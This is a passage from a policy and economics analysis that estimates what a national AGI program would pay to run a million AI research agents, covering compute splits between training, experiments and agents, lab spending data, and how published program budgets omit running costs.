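A program that owned its chips would avoid these increases on the chips it already had. The difference between renting and owning could be large, since renting a B300 at the end of November cost more than four times as much as a big cloud company pays to own and run a GB300. But the program would still have to buy chips in the same tight market, and an order for 5% of the world's supply could push up the price.

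### A three-year projection

To project the bill, multiply it each year by the changes in fleet size and cost:

next year's bill = this year's bill × growth in agents × growth in tokens per agent-hour × growth in cost per token

The two cases below both begin in 2027 with a million agents running day and night. In the low case, the program pays $3 per agent-hour, close to the cost of using its own chips. It keeps the number of agents, model quality and workload the same, so the fourfold fall in costs each year cuts its bill by the same factor.

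In the high case, the program pays $12 per agent-hour, close to the cost at November's rents. It always runs the latest model, which uses up all the savings, so an agent-hour still costs $12 in 2029. The fleet grows 70% a year, about as fast as the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low case: agents | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | |
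| Low case: cost per agent-hour | $3 | $0.75 | $0.19 | |
| **Low case: bill** | **$26 billion** | **$6.6 billion** | **$1.6 billion** | **$34 billion** |
| High case: agents | 1 million | 1.7 million | 2.9 million | |
| High case: cost per agent-hour | $12 | $12 | $12 | |
| **High case: bill** | **$105 billion** | **$179 billion** | **$304 billion** | **$588 billion** |

The bills differ by a factor of four in 2027 and 185 in 2029. Most of that gap depends on what the program does with its savings, so a better forecast of token prices would narrow it only a little. In the low case, the program spends about three-quarters of the money in the first year, so the total would drop only from $34 billion to $29 billion if costs fell tenfold a year instead of fourfold.

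The low case is hard to believe after the first year. By 2029, the program would be running agents no better than those of 2027, while the labs it was supposed to keep up with used much better ones. It would also need to rent its chips on short contracts or find other uses for the ones it no longer needed. For planning, it is more reasonable to assume that the program keeps upgrading its model but holds the fleet at a million agents. It would then pay about the same amount every year, for a three-year total of $79 billion at $3 an hour or $315 billion at $12.

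The high case could hit chip supply limits before 2029. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and three more years of 70% growth would take it to about $4.9 trillion. Epoch AI warns that rapid growth in this spending is not guaranteed to continue after 2026. If the industry grew more slowly, the program could expand its fleet at 70% a year only by taking a growing share of the world's chips.

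## Dividing compute between training, experiments and agents

Running a million agents for a year would cost $26 billion to $105 billion, enough to pay for at least 34 training runs the size of Grok 3's, which cost about $450 million to $770 million. But training runs are growing quickly. Dean forecasts that the leading company will finish a run 50 times as large as Grok 3's in March 2027. At $1.60 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $22 billion, nearly as much as the lowest estimate for running the agents for a year.

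A program might avoid paying for two sets of chips by training the model first and then running the agents on the same cluster.

### How many agents a training cluster could run

Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6PD operations. The model performs about two operations per parameter to predict each token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Generating a token requires only the prediction, or 2P operations. (If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as DeepSeek V4 Pro does, P counts just those.)

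If training lasts T seconds, the cluster performs 6PD ÷ T operations a second. A copy that writes r tokens a second needs 2P × r, so the cluster can run:

copies = (6PD ÷ T) ÷ (2P × r) = 3D ÷ (r × T)

The size of the model cancels out. A model with twice as many parameters needs twice as large a cluster to train in the same time, but each copy also needs twice as much computation. For a run of 30 trillion tokens over 100 days, with copies that write 50 tokens a second:

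3 × 30 trillion ÷ (50 × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 208,000 copies

The number of copies the cluster can run depends on how quickly it processed the training text. A program that trained on the same text in 50 days would need twice as many chips and could run twice as many copies. A program that used 100 times as much compute to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text could run only ten times as many copies.

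The formula assumes that chips do inference as efficiently as training and that agents only write. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro test, new tokens used under 8% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, compared with the 40% that Berg and Ho assume for training. Agents also read, and in the AgentX recordings the chips processed about 13 new input tokens for each output token, even with a cache. On the other hand, those agents wrote only about 12 tokens a second on average, because they spent much of their time reading or waiting.

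| Assumption added | Copies the cluster could run |
|---|---|
| Same utilization as training, constant writing at 50 tokens a second | 208,000 |
| Inference at a fifth of training utilization | 42,000 |
| 13 new input tokens for each output token | 3,000 |
| Average output of 12 tokens a second | 12,000 |

A cluster that could apparently run 208,000 copies might therefore run about 12,000 working agents. Running them for 100 days would cost as much as the training run, because both would occupy the cluster for the same length of time. A million agents would need about 80 clusters of this size.

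The utilization figure is the weakest part of this estimate. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for the first stage of training. For reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference, they give 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. Based on the middle of those ranges, inference would be two to seven times less efficient than training, so a factor of five is reasonable. The final number would roughly double if the training run used 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, because chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast.

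### When training is mostly inference

In reinforcement learning, the model uses inference to attempt a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. For a model with P parameters, writing a token takes 2P operations and learning from it takes about 6P, so writing accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. But if the chips are a fifth as efficient when writing, writing takes up about 63% of their time. Discarding some attempts before the learning step would raise that share.

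A cluster doing reinforcement learning is already running many copies of the model, and some of their tasks could be real research. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in training code and a test confirms that the fix works. The national program gets the repaired code and can also train the next version of the model on the record of the agent's work. A budget that charged the agent's tokens to both training and research would count them twice.

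Dean expected almost all training to take this form by late 2027. In that forecast, 95% of the compute for training runs goes to post-training, which covers everything after the model's initial training on text. The company keeps improving the large model it trained in 2026 instead of starting a new one, so the cluster does not come free after 100 days.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* raises a similar doubt about using a training cluster to run millions of copies of an AI agent. The agents are meant to help build a better model, and training that model also takes compute. To do both at once, a program would have to buy more chips or slow down either the training or the agents.

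### How labs divide their compute now

The best figures for a leading lab are for Anthropic in 2025. Epoch AI estimates, based on reporting by The Information, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference for customers. The first figure is Anthropic's reported spending on training its models, which Epoch AI takes to mean all R&D compute. Epoch AI calculated the second from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. They add up to the $6.8 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The match is reassuring but isn't independent evidence, since the total also comes from The Information.

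Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went to R&D, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). That would put R&D compute at about $6 billion or more in six months, compared with $4.1 billion in all of 2025.

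| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference for customers | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Over $6 billion | Under $3 billion | Over two-thirds |
| OpenAI, 2025 | | | About half |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

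The two Chinese companies have high R&D shares mainly because they had few paying customers. Anthropic's R&D share is more surprising because it seems to have risen while the company's revenue grew several times over. Part of the change may come from accounting, since "compute and infrastructure" in the filing could cover more than the cloud bill in the 2025 estimate.

Anthropic's spending jumped to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and the company attributed most of the fall in its profit margin to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra. A program that suddenly needed chips to run many agents might have to pay a similar premium.

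A government program may have no customers to serve, so it could put nearly all its compute into R&D. But if it took over a lab's chips, it might not get all of them. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 ran Claude on other companies' cloud platforms, and a lab may not be able to move the chips on those platforms to research.

Internal agents most likely fall under R&D in these accounts. Companies normally count spending as a cost of serving customers only if it helps earn revenue, and an agent that debugs a researcher's code earns none. Epoch AI derived its $2.7 billion figure for Anthropic from the company's gross margin, so the figure should exclude internal use. Agents that help the sales or legal staff probably belong under general expenses instead.

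That sets an upper limit on the labs' spending on automated research but doesn't show how close they are to it. The earlier estimate for 1,000 Anthropic researchers was 0.6% to 2.4% of the company's compute spending at API prices. At serving cost, it falls to 0.2% to 0.7% if the gross margin is 70%.

### The split in AI 2027

Dean forecast how the leading company would divide its compute, quarter by quarter, through the end of 2027. The shares for four periods are:

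| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running agents for research | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Agents' share of compute stays at 6% throughout 2027 because Dean expected the company to have plenty of research labor by then but too few chips to test its ideas. Experiments get 1.5 times as much compute as agents in 2026 and almost six times as much by late 2027. The forecast implies spending of about $32 billion on experiments, $28 billion on training runs and $7 billion on agents in 2027.

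Dean describes these shares as a best guess, and the figures for 2024 look doubtful. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, whereas Dean assigns training runs twice as much compute as synthetic data and ten times as much as experiments. Dean also counts attempts at larger models that OpenAI might not have released, which explains some of the difference. Still, experiments probably took well over 4% of compute, so a rise to 35% would be a smaller change than the table shows.

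The 4% for agents in 2026 also seems high compared with the 0.2% to 0.7% calculated for Anthropic. But if use kept doubling every month, as Epoch AI observed in October, and total compute stayed constant, Anthropic's share would reach 4% in three to five months.

A program could easily overlook the cost of monitoring. Dean assumed that a model about a tenth as expensive as the one it monitored would check half of the tokens that agents and customers used, so monitoring would cost 5% as much as the inference itself. For a million agents, that adds $1.3 billion to $5.3 billion a year. The same rule gives 1% of the company's compute for late 2027, but the table has 4%, and Dean doesn't explain the difference.

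Even the leading labs' combined chips would support fairly few agents if 6% of them were used to run agents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the earlier rate of 2.7 H100-equivalents per agent, 6% of that total could run about 136,000 agents. The actual number would be lower, because many of those chips were older and slower at inference than the GB300s used to calculate that rate.

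### Why experiments might limit the fleet

The case for a small fleet of agents rests on the claim that labs have more ideas than they can test. Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the project would go about five times as fast with ten times the compute. If that relationship holds for smaller changes, the speed of research is proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.7. Diverting 10% of the compute to agents would then slow the work by about 7%, and the agents would have to make up at least that loss.

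The magazine concludes that a lab should run no copies if their ideas are only as good as those of its best human researchers. It argues that the lab already has enough ideas of that quality, and more of them would have to wait for chips.

This argument assumes that research labor only supplies ideas. Much of the work OpenAI's agents do is writing code and monitoring training runs, and doing that well makes experiments less wasteful even if the lab's ideas don't improve. The overnight test on 64 chips costs about $2,100, at $2.74 per chip-hour for 12 hours. An hour of an agent's time costs at most $12 to serve, so a one-hour check would pay for itself if it prevented one failed test in 175.

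The magazine guessed that labs use 60% of their compute for customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments. Anthropic's accounts show almost the reverse, with at least 60% going to R&D. A lab with that much research compute loses a smaller share of it by moving a few percent of its total compute to agents.

### Better use of the same chips

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner accepts that experiment compute is probably the most important limit on automated research, but argues that automated researchers could use it at least ten times as effectively as people do. They could check their code more carefully before a run, use the results of all the lab's past experiments to choose new ones, and test ideas on small models first. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took only eight chips and a few days to train. If automated researchers found ways to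 train models with less compute, the same chips could run more experiments.

The evidence for a tenfold gain is mostly informal. Aschenbrenner asked colleagues at AI labs, who agreed that avoiding simple bugs and low-value experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He also points out that some researchers get ten times as much done as others with the same chips. But the best agents of 2026 still make the kind of mistake he expects automated researchers to avoid. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit too low and lost 22% of its runs.

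Careful checking also costs money. He imagines 1,000 automated researchers spending a month checking the code for one experiment. At 160 hours each and $3 to $12 an hour, they would cost about $500,000 to $1.9 million. If their work cut the experiment's compute by two-thirds, it would pay for itself only on an experiment that would otherwise have cost more than about $700,000 to $2.9 million. Such checking could make sense before a major training run, but it would make no sense for a $2,100 test.

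He also reports an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning and should contribute more to progress at the leading labs if extra research effort were so valuable. Academics have far fewer chips than the labs, so we would expect their influence to be limited if experiments were the bottleneck. But they also can't see most of the labs' code or results, which automated researchers could see.

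Even a tenfold improvement doesn't by itself justify a larger fleet of agents, because if agents make each experiment more productive, an extra chip for experiments also becomes more valuable. Aschenbrenner, the most optimistic of these writers, still left half of the chips for experiments and training in his calculation.

### Measuring how far labor can replace compute

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough research labor can make up for a shortage of chips. When it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labor soon stops helping.

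A standard formula that combines experiment compute E with research labor L is:

output = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where elasticity = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

The table shows how much faster research would go with more labor if experiments were held constant. The elasticities are examples rather than estimates, and the equal weights on labor and experiments are also assumed.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1 million times |
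|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 times | 30 times | 250,000 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a program gets most of the possible benefit from the first tenfold increase in labor. Running a million agents would then waste money unless the program also had far more chips for experiments.

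Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the real number in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of a formula like this one. Compute and labor were substitutes in the first version but complements in the second, which accounted for full-scale experiments needing more compute each year as the leading models grow.

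The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they can, a lab with more chips can run many more useful tests. If they have to test ideas near full scale, the growth in model size uses up the extra chips. Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that small models are enough. The data don't show whether he is right, and they end before agents did much research, so they include nothing like a thousandfold increase in labor.

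*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. It also cites estimates, based on limited data and simplified models, suggesting that better AI would add to research labor faster than new improvements became harder to find. That would help keep a large fleet of agents productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that human labor can also run short while agents can do only part of the research. Extra inference is then worth less, because the agents' work piles up waiting for people.

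The elasticity also affects how a program should divide its spending as agents get cheaper. Suppose research labor becomes 100 times cheaper relative to experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5, the program should spend ten times as much on experiments per dollar of labor as before. It would still use ten times as much labor per experiment, because each hour costs so little. With an elasticity of 2, it should spend one-hundredth as much on experiments per dollar of labor as before. Dean's forecast that experiments will take a growing share as research labor becomes plentiful fits the first case.

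### What METR found at Anthropic

Actual acceleration at a lab is better evidence than a formula fitted to data from before agents were useful. Until recently, most evidence of acceleration came from asking employees. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a staff survey, whose problems included its sample size and how it framed its questions. Earlier METR research had shown that people have trouble answering such questions accurately.

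METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, used the company's internal data to estimate a twofold speedup, perhaps 80% of it due to AI. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts because of this estimate. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, and the estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

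If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it made research about 1.8 times as fast. That speedup is consistent with all three rows of the table, though it rules out agents being useless while experiments are the bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.5, the speedup would be close to its maximum of two. With a higher elasticity, Anthropic could gain much more by adding agents. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times is wide enough to allow either case. If the same method showed a threefold or fourfold speedup a year from now, it would be much harder to explain if agents and experiments were strong complements, unless the lab had also greatly increased its experiments.

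The speedup from agents seems to take little compute. By the Gemini researcher's rule of thumb, getting the same speedup from compute alone would take about 2.3 times as many chips. If Anthropic's researchers use agents about as much as OpenAI's do, the agents take up less than 1% of Anthropic's compute. This is an average return, and the next 1% would probably add less, but it suggests that labs in 2026 were still some way from running too many agents.

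### What the split means for the size of a fleet

A program could compare these views by calculating how many agents it could run under each on the same budget. Suppose it spends $100 billion a year on compute and puts 41% of that into experiments and agents together, as in Dean's forecast for late 2027. The middle row uses the Gemini researcher's guess. If progress grows with experiment compute to the power of 0.7 and with agent labor to the power of 0.3, the best split is 70% for experiments and 30% for agents.

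| Spending on experiments for each dollar on agents | Annual spending on agents | Agents at $12 an hour | Agents at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.80 (*AI 2027*, late 2027) | $6 billion | 57,000 | 228,000 |
| $2.30 (Gemini researcher's guess) | $12 billion | 117,000 | 468,000 |
| $1 (an even split) | $20.5 billion | 195,000 | 780,000 |

None of these programs could run a million agents, even though $100 billion is at least twice the annual compute spending of either OpenAI or Anthropic in late 2026. Under Dean's shares, a million agents would require a total compute budget of $438 billion to $1.75 trillion a year. In the forecast, 6% of a much smaller budget pays for fleets of that size only because each copy costs about $16,000 a year, compared with $26,000 to $105,000 here.

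The program wouldn't have to choose one of these ratios in advance. OpenAI reassigned chips within a week in August, and the program could shift a few percent of its chips from experiments to agents for a month to see whether research sped up. Chips that suit both uses would make this easier. Specialized inference chips like the ones in Dean's forecast would run agents more cheaply, but the program might not be able to switch them to experiments if it turned out to have too many agents.

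## Finding the running cost in published program budgets

None of the best-known proposals for a national AGI program divides its compute between training, experiments and agents. Berg and Ho consider spending of $244 billion a year. In *The Project*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects a trillion-dollar cluster. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the company Gladstone AI, suggests a program costing well over $300 billion a year. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation includes no price, and neither does *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank.

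| Source | Figure | What it covers | Provision for running agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho | $244 billion a year for three years; separately, 27 million H100-equivalents | A 100-day training run | None |
| *Situational Awareness* | $1 trillion | A training cluster | Expects larger inference fleets, without a price |
| The commission | None | Multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies | None |
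| Special Competitive Studies Project | None | Several parallel programs and an infrastructure bank | Government access to AI applications, without a price |
| Harris and Harris | "Significantly more" than $300 billion a year | Infrastructure, security, AI control and oversight | None |

### What the figures pay for

The $244 billion isn't an estimate of what a program would need. It is 0.8% of US GDP, the share that went to NASA at the peak of the Apollo program, and Berg and Ho work out how much compute that would buy. (The peak of the original Manhattan Project, at 0.4%, gives $122 billion.) They assume three years of spending, or $732 billion in total. With 80% going to hardware and chips improving by 30% a year for the money, it would buy:

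0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second

That is the 16-bit speed of about 17 million H100s. The 27 million is calculated differently, by projecting Nvidia's sales to US companies, adding the chips they already have, and assuming that the project takes over most of the total. It shouldn't be combined with the $244 billion, because dividing $244 billion by 27 million gives about $9,000 per H100-equivalent, a fifth of what Berg and Ho assume an H100 costs.

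The 27 million chips would include those that companies use to serve their customers. Berg and Ho assign all of them to one 100-day run. At 40% utilization and 8-bit precision, the run would use about 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP, close to their headline figure of 2 × 10^29, which is 500 times the training compute of Grok 3. They also give a figure of 3 × 10^29 for these chips, which is more than their stated assumptions produce. They say that experiments and smaller trial runs would delay the project, but they don't set aside any chips for that work.

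If the chips last four years, 100 days is about 7% of their working life. Berg and Ho don't say what the chips would do for the other 93%, because they were estimating how large a training run could get. Their figure therefore can't serve as a full program budget without further work.

Aschenbrenner mentions the chips that would run the agents but doesn't price them, perhaps because he expected companies to build most of them for their customers. He writes in *Situational Awareness* that inference fleets should be "much larger still" than training clusters. He also suggests that automated researchers could find a way to train on all the inference chips, which would provide at least ten times more compute. That implies an inference fleet about ten times the size of the training cluster. In *The Project*, he predicts that Congress will appropriate "trillions for chips and power", but he doesn't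 divide the money between training and inference.

In a recommendation only a few sentences long, the commission asks Congress for multiyear contracting authority with "associated funding" and for a priority rating that would put the government first in line for chips and other supplies. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a critique of the proposal, points out that the rest of the nearly 800-page report has no fuller account of the plan. Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* likewise reported that the commission had no specific investment strategies. Multiyear contracts could pay for inference as easily as for data centers, but the commission does not ask for inference funding in the recommendation.

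In a memo, the Special Competitive Studies Project argues that the country could afford several AGI programs at once because AGI "is not a pure hardware game". One program would be a cluster on a military base near Washington that gave the government ready access to AGI applications. Using those applications would take inference, so the memo comes closer than most to including the running cost, but it gives no figure for how many people or agents would use the cluster. The memo also proposes an infrastructure bank that would offer loans, loan guarantees and equity investments. These suit projects that earn money, and agents working on the government's own research would earn nothing to repay a loan.

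Harris and Harris base their figure on the $300 billion that the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI. Some of the chips bought with that money would run models for customers, so the benchmark includes a lot of inference, but none of it is identified as research by agents. Harris and Harris expect millions of agents to take over AI research, but their funding section doesn't attach a cost to those agents. The benchmark is also out of date, since AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

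### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, a federal program led by the Department of Energy, plans to use research agents and aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. It covers subjects such as fusion, materials and nuclear cleanup, and isn't an attempt to build AGI, but its funding is an example of how the government pays for inference.

Agents were part of the plan from the start. The November 2025 executive order, quoted in Lockwood's *The Genesis Mission*, calls for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, and for computers that can handle "large-scale model training, simulation, and inference". Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said in June that it would use agents to connect different kinds of computers, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). Slides from Argonne National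 Laboratory (2026) include the question of what 10-year problem a team could solve in two years with 200 people and "unlimited frontier AI".

The budget has no separate line for that AI. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests a single sum of $1.2 billion for the office that runs the mission, which would pay for supercomputers, their operation, and upgrades to the labs' infrastructure. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) names three machines that the money would support, while the White House budget puts the number at seven. If the labs ran agents on these machines, the operating money would cover their power and staff, so the request may include some money for inference, but there is no way to tell how much.

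It was also unclear whether Congress would provide the $1.2 billion. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the policy think tank IFP, reported that the House had signaled it would leave the money out and that the Senate was still deliberating. The department had awarded $320 million to develop the mission's platform and planned another $294 million for research teams, mostly from its regular appropriations. In July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described contributions of research awards, datasets and facilities from more than 15 agencies. In February, Gil had declined to give an expected total cost, according to FedScoop.

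Much of the inference comes from AI companies instead. IFP notes that members of the mission's consortium are expected to contribute "AI tokens" along with computing power and expertise. The table shows how many agents some of their commitments would fund at the $38 floor, assuming the whole amount buys inference at API prices and lasts one year.

| Commitment | Value | Agents running day and night for a year |
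|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: coding agent access for about 2,000 researchers | $4 million | 12 |
| OpenAI: API support for two large projects | $3 million | 9 |
| OpenAI: discounted API use | Up to $10 million | 30 |
| Google: AI tokens and cloud credits | $40 million | 120 |
| Eleven companies: AI tools and compute credits | $2.4 billion | 7,200 |

The first three rows come from OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), the fourth from Google Cloud (2026), and the last from Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). The rows may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The figure of 7,200 is much too high as an estimate of the number of agents, because $1.5 billion of the $2.4 billion comes from the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, and much of that may be hardware access or software.

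OpenAI's $4 million works out to $2,000 per researcher. The median researcher at OpenAI would use that much in a little over three days. This suggests that these researchers will use agents far less than OpenAI's own staff do, though the comparison is inexact because OpenAI may value access to its coding agent differently from API tokens.

The discounted offer is better evidence of what a government might pay. Researchers can get up to $10 million of API use for $2.5 million, a quarter of the list price. If OpenAI's gross margin at list price were 75%, the discounted price would just cover the cost of serving the tokens. A national program might therefore be able to license a model at close to serving cost, but we can infer little from an offer of this size about the price of running a million agents.

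Donations also make the budget understate the size of the program. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) counted more than $800 million in partner commitments, including model access, computing credits, expertise and direct funding. If the companies stopped contributing, the department would have to pay for inference or do without it. Research funding is already contentious. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports in November that the department was diverting research money to Genesis.

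### Why the running cost drops out

These proposals omit the running cost partly because of how they define success. The commission wanted the country to "acquire" AGI, as if the work would end once the model existed. Berg and Ho express their result as the size of a training run. An analyst can estimate the cost of a training run from a few numbers, including the price of chips, their speed and the number of days. But the cost of running agents depends on choices a program hasn't yet made, such as which model to run and how many copies.

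The period an estimate covers also matters. Berg and Ho's calculation stops after 100 days, when training ends and most of the agents would start work. Similarly, if training took most of a program's first year, that year's budget would include little of the running cost, which would rise sharply in the second year.

Private-sector habits may also contribute. AI companies sell most of their inference, so an analyst can reasonably treat it as a cost that revenue will cover. Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference for customers in 2025, which helped bring in $4.5 billion in revenue. A closed program's agents might produce valuable research, but no customers would pay for their tokens.

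Harris and Harris would keep some of that revenue by letting the project sell models that it could release securely. Covering the $26 billion to $105 billion annual cost of a million agents from sales would take about $37 billion to $150 billion in annual revenue even at a 70% gross margin, and $65 billion to $263 billion at Anthropic's 2025 margin of 40%. The program would also need more chips to serve the customers. Harris and Harris want the profits to go to the private investors who funded the work, which would leave less money for the agents.

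They expect the government to pay directly for security, AI control and oversight, because investors have little reason to fund them. The government could then be paying to monitor agents whose running cost appears in a company's accounts, so a reader would need both budgets to see the whole cost.

### The case for leaving it out

Adding a running cost to these figures would arguably count the same chips twice. When training ends, the program can run agents on the training cluster. At the earlier rate of 2.7 H100-equivalents per agent, a million agents would need 2.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the 27 million. A budget that covers the cluster already includes these chips, and the $3 to $12 per agent-hour used to calculate the annual bill also includes the cost of owning or renting chips.

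The extra cash cost would mostly be for power, staff and repairs. Berg and Ho estimate that their 27 million H100-equivalents would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. A million agents would take a tenth of that. At an assumed electricity price of $70 per megawatt-hour:

0.74 gigawatts × 8,760 hours × $70 per megawatt-hour ≈ $450 million a year

The true electricity cost is probably higher, because Berg and Ho assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year and include 40% utilization in their power estimate. The New Carlisle data center uses 1.1 gigawatts for about 700,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the agents' electricity would cost about $2.6 billion, which is still a tenth or less of the $26 billion to $105 billion bill.

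Whether the program can avoid buying more chips depends on the schedule. If training needs C chips and the agents need A chips, the program has to own:

- the larger of C and A, if they take turns
- C + A, if they run at the same time

C is 27 million and A is 2.7 million, or 10% of C. A program wouldn't need a second fleet if it trained one model, paused, and used the cluster to run agents, or if it needed only a few agents during training. Ten thousand agents would take 27,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% of the cluster, which is far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of the cluster's size.

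The argument is weaker if training never really stops, as Dean forecasts for 2027. Even with one 100-day run a year, agents paused during training would lose 27% of their working time, and with two runs they would lose 55%. They also couldn't help monitor the run or design the next model during the pause.

A cluster can also be too small for the fleet. The earlier example cluster could run only about 12,000 agents, so a program that owned one like it couldn't run a million even after training ended.

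Berg and Ho's cluster might also be too small if the model were much larger. *Situational Awareness* includes a rule of thumb that model size, and therefore inference cost, grows with the square root of training compute. A training run with 500 times the compute of Grok 3's would then produce a model about 22 times as expensive to run as Grok 3. Aschenbrenner expects better algorithms to cancel out most of this increase. If they cancelled only about half of it and each agent needed ten times as many chips as one running Kimi K3, a million agents would fill the cluster.

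Borrowing chips from cloud companies during training might not work either. Harris and Harris knew of several teams studying whether an existing data center could be secured against attacks by other governments, and the teams had tentatively concluded that it couldn't. If the agents had access to the program's most valuable secrets, they might have to run in the same kind of specially built facility as the training run. Critics have also pointed out that inference data centers differ from training ones. Hyperdimensional notes that inference centers need to be close to large cities, but distance matters much less for agents than for customers waiting for an answer.

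### Dividing Berg and Ho's chips

Suppose a program with 27 million H100-equivalents trains, experiments and runs agents all at once. Each agent takes 2.7 H100-equivalents, and the program spends $2.30 on experiments for each dollar spent on agents, following the Gemini researcher's guess. Every agent then uses 2.7 for inference and 6.3 for experiments, so the number left for training is:

27 million − 9 × number of agents

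The table assumes that training efficiency doesn't change with cluster size. The last column is how long the program would need to complete Berg and Ho's run on the remaining chips.

| Agents | H100-equivalents for agents | For experiments | For training | Size of a 100-day run | Time for the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 million | 460 times Grok 3 | 100 days |
| 100,000 | 270,000 | 630,000 | 26.1 million | 450 times | 103 days |
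| 500,000 | 1.35 million | 3.15 million | 22.5 million | 380 times | 120 days |
| 1 million | 2.7 million | 6.3 million | 18 million | 310 times | 150 days |
| 2 million | 5.4 million | 12.6 million | 9 million | 150 times | 300 days |
| 3 million | 8.1 million | 18.9 million | 0 | No run | Never |

Running a million agents would make the training run a third smaller or delay it by 50 days. Berg and Ho cite roughly fourfold annual growth in training compute, so making the run a third smaller is equivalent to losing about three and a half months of growth. Most of the reduction comes from the experiments, which use more than twice as many chips as the agents.

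If each agent needed ten times as many chips, every number in the first column would fall by a factor of ten. A fleet of 100,000 agents would then shrink the training run by a third, and 300,000 would leave nothing for training.

The program could keep the full run by buying another 9 million H100-equivalents for the million agents and their experiments. Berg and Ho's formula implies an average price of about $42,000, so this would cost around $380 billion, adding about half to the $732 billion. The program might also be unable to buy that many quickly, because the world may have around 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and the program would already have taken about half that number.

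Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms have made training about three times as efficient each year. If agents made that research 1.8 times as fast, roughly the effect METR's estimate implies for Anthropic, they would make up for the third of compute missing from the smaller training run in about five months. That is longer than the run itself, and many of their discoveries would come too late for the model already in training. So a program that planned only one run should give nearly all its chips to training, while one that planned a series of models would have much more reason to run agents. METR's estimate is for a lab with far fewer agents, so it may not apply to a million of them.

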